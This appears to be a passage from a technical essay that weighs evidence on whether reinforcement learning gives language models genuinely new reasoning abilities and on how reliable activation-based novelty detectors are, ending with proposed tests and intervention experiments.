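A model's pass@256 can fall even if the model has learned to solve new problems, because it may have lost the ability to solve others. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. During ordinary reinforcement learning, their model with 7 billion parameters became able to solve some problems that the base model had never solved in 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others.

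Their explanation is that when training uses eight attempts per problem, a single success suggests a success rate of 1/8 per attempt, which already gives a pass@256 of almost 1. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256 and only narrows the model's set of solutions, which can make it fail on other problems. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training problems, average accuracy on two difficult test sets rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

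If that is right, training should do less damage when it concentrates on problems the model rarely or never solves. The table compares pass@256 for the base model, ordinary reinforcement learning and a method that concentrates on those problems.

| Test | Base model | Ordinary training | Training on rarely solved problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
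| MinervaMath | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

The new method avoids nearly all the losses, which supports the explanation, but it is less clear that the method adds much. Only AIME shows a large gain, and its 10-point increase amounts to three of 30 problems. Luck also affects the count of newly solvable problems, because a problem that the base model solves in 0.2% of attempts has a 60% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts.

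*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) provides a much clearer case, using problems for which the original model had a pass@k of zero. Ordinary reinforcement learning gets no learning signal from such problems, since every attempt receives the same reward. The researchers first gave partial credit for each test that an answer passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps after the switch, the model solved less than 1% of the problems. Then its success rate rose suddenly, and pass@k ended close to 100%. Elicitation alone is a poor explanation for a change from zero to nearly 100%.

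*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets out a middle position. The probability of solving a long problem is roughly the product of the probabilities of getting each step right. A solution with 50 steps, each correct 80% of the time, succeeds about once in 70,000 attempts, so its pass@256 is 0.4%. If training raises the reliability of each step to 95%, a single attempt succeeds 7.7% of the time and pass@256 is almost 1. The model uses the same kinds of step as before, but it now solves a problem that it could not practically solve before training. This is a new capability by the definition above, although inspecting the model's internals might reveal no new operation.

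Training for longer has had mixed effects. In the 7-billion-parameter model of *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), pass@k at the largest k fell sharply for the first 160 steps, then rose slowly for the rest of training. Chen, Zheng and colleagues instead found that the damage built up in later passes over a single set of about 7,500 mathematics problems. Repeating so few problems may narrow a model more than training on several subjects does.

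The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the dispute unresolved, and *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) still describes the question as debated. But several papers now give a conditional answer. In the controlled experiments of *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), reinforcement learning raised pass@128 above the base model's only when pretraining had not covered the task heavily and the training problems were at the edge of what the model could do.

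*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) makes the condition more exact for a small artificial world, where the outcome depended on the expected number of groups of attempts that contained a success with the new behaviour. If such a success occurs once in 10,000 attempts and training uses 10,000 groups of eight, about eight groups will contain one. With 100 groups, probably none would, so training would have nothing new to reinforce.

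Reinforcement learning seems to add new abilities on some tasks and draw out existing ones on others, depending on how well pretraining covered the task. Mathematics is common in pretraining data, so most of the improvement on standard mathematics tests probably comes from abilities the model already had. On tasks that pretraining hardly covered, reinforcement learning can add an ability if the model first succeeds at least once, which gives training something to reinforce. The evidence comes from fairly small models and short training runs, so it is a weak guide to the largest models.

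### Large internal changes with little new ability

The size of an internal change is a poor guide to how much ability a model has gained. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked the features of a fixed sparse autoencoder through training. About 86% of the total increase in feature strength came in the first 50 steps, when the model was mainly learning to format its answers. Its reasoning improved more slowly. Another 2,000 steps of training from an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, even under grading that ignored format. A detector that compared checkpoints would therefore have found the most novelty when reasoning was improving least.

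The paper also examined 29 problems that the trained model got right but a base model got wrong when it always chose its most likely next token. When the base model sampled its tokens instead and had 64 attempts at each problem, it solved all 29.

*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) examined 13 checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter model during reinforcement learning on GSM8K. A linear probe at the final answer token could tell early checkpoints from late ones with an AUROC of 0.93, but at the reasoning tokens it did little better than chance. The model's accuracy with one attempt rose only from 58.0% to 61.3% over the same period.

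They also inserted arithmetic mistakes into correct solutions and trained probes to detect them from the activations. For one kind of mistake, the AUROC stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 at all 13 checkpoints, a range no wider than the uncertainty of each estimate. The AUROC for the other two kinds was just as stable. The model's internal response to mistakes hardly changed, even though its activations at the answer token shifted a great deal.

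Bangera and Gupta conclude that training changed the model's output but not its reasoning. This is broader than their evidence, because probes for three kinds of arithmetic mistake can't show that the rest of the model's reasoning stayed the same. Their first checkpoint also comes after 200 training steps, so they missed most of the change if this model changed as quickly as the one above. Pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, but that is a difference of three problems out of 128, which could be chance.

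*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 sparse autoencoder features with no measurable link to reasoning at the first few checkpoints and a clear one by the end of training. It takes them as direct evidence that reinforcement learning builds new reasoning behaviour from scratch. But, as with crosscoder features, the same pattern would appear if the model had started using an old operation in a new place, which Venhoff and colleagues think is what usually happens. To decide between these explanations, we would have to strengthen the 13 features in the base model and see whether the behaviour appears.

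### Why a flag is still some evidence

The best argument for watching a model's internal changes is that they can come before a visible improvement. In delayed generalisation, or grokking, a model performs badly on new examples for a long time and then improves abruptly. Its weights have been changing all along, so the change may be visible in its activations before it appears in its test results.

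A model's accuracy can jump suddenly even when its internal change is steady. Suppose a model always gives its highest-scoring answer. The wrong answer has a score of 0, and training slowly and steadily raises the right answer's score from −4 to 1. Accuracy stays at zero until the right answer's score passes 0, then jumps to 100%.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* describes a similar case in an artificial world, where every successful group of attempts strengthened one shared mechanism and the new behaviour then suddenly appeared everywhere. A detector might have found the mechanism while it was still too weak to affect the results.

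The 450 flat steps in *RL Grokking Recipe* are less informative because the evidence is about behaviour. The model may have been assembling a solution gradually, or it may have made no progress until a lucky success. Only in the first case would its activations have given an early warning. Simpler signals could also give one. In the example with two answers, the probability of the right one rises from 2% to 27% as its score goes from −4 to −1, so recording probabilities as well as final answers would show the change.

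How much should a flag change our minds? Suppose 5% of retrained models have a new capability of the kind we care about. A detector flags 80% of those models, but it also flags 40% of the others, since almost any retraining changes the activations somewhat. By Bayes' rule,

P(new capability | flag) = (0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.4) = 0.04 / 0.42 ≈ 9.5%

Out of 1,000 retrained models, 50 have the new capability, and the detector flags 40 of them. It also flags 380 of the other 950. A flag nearly doubles the probability that a model has the capability, from 5% to 9.5%, but more than nine in ten flagged models still lack it. Without a flag, the probability falls to 1.7%.

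These figures are invented, but as with rare unsafe inputs, the false-positive rate matters most. It would have to fall from 40% to about 4% for the probability after a flag to reach 50%. Flags at several layers wouldn't help much, because even two independent flags would raise the probability only to 17%, and flags at neighbouring layers are far from independent.

A good behavioural test can provide much stronger evidence. If 90% of models with the new capability pass the test and 5% of models without it also pass, a model that is flagged and then passes has about a 65% probability of having the capability.

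### Tests that would establish a new capability

The first requirement is a set of tasks that were in neither version's training data. The tasks should vary both in ways that affect the answer and in ways that don't, as in the addition example, so that a memorised answer doesn't count as a success. There should also be enough tasks to detect a difference between the versions. With 128 problems and a success rate near 95%, the standard error of each version's result is about two percentage points, so a difference of two or three points is weak evidence that one version is better.

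Both versions then need equally good elicitation. Each should get its own best prompt, because a prompt that suits a chat model may suit its base model badly. Both should get the same number of attempts, the same length limit and the same small amount of fine-tuning. Small differences matter. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* notes that an earlier study recovered much of the gain from reinforcement learning by starting Qwen3's answers with a short cue such as "Alright".

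The marking also has to give credit for correct answers in the wrong place, because base models often misplace them. When Chen, Zheng and colleagues accepted a correct answer in any of a model's boxed results, the base model's scores rose on every test. Stricter marking would have counted part of this difference as new ability.

Even careful elicitation can't prove that the earlier version is unable to do a task. If it fails all 256 attempts, we can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 1.2%. With 1,024 failures and no successes, the limit is 0.3%. We can conclude in practice that the earlier version couldn't do the task with a stated amount of elicitation, which is enough for most decisions about a model.

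These tests can establish that a capability is new. To show that the flagged activations are responsible for it, we have to change them. We can remove the pattern from the retrained model, for example by resetting the activations along the flagged directions to their values in the earlier version. If the pattern produces the capability, the capability should disappear while unrelated ones remain, and it should return when we restore the retrained model's values. Resetting the same number of random directions should have much less effect.

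Adding the pattern to the earlier version of the model is also a useful experiment. If adding one fixed vector gives that version the skill, then it already had most of what the skill requires. Success would therefore confirm that the pattern matters, but count against the claim that the capability is new. Failure is harder to interpret, because the vector may have been a poor one.

Interventions can also produce activations that no real input would produce. The model may then fail because the intervention damaged it, in which case the lost skill isn't evidence about the pattern. Venhoff and colleagues saw this kind of damage in a control experiment. When they replaced their trained vectors with random ones of the same length, two hybrids did worse than the base models with no steering. The loss equalled 28% of the gap for one pair of models and 13% for the other. The method of removal also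 matters. In the experiment on massive activations, setting four values to zero ruined the model, but replacing such values with their averages did no harm.

It is therefore safer to use values that occur naturally, such as averages or activations copied from another real prompt, and to make the smallest change that has an effect. A novelty detector can help check the result. If the edited activations score far above those of ordinary inputs, the experiment has probably pushed the model outside its normal range, and we should repeat it with a gentler change before drawing conclusions about the skill.
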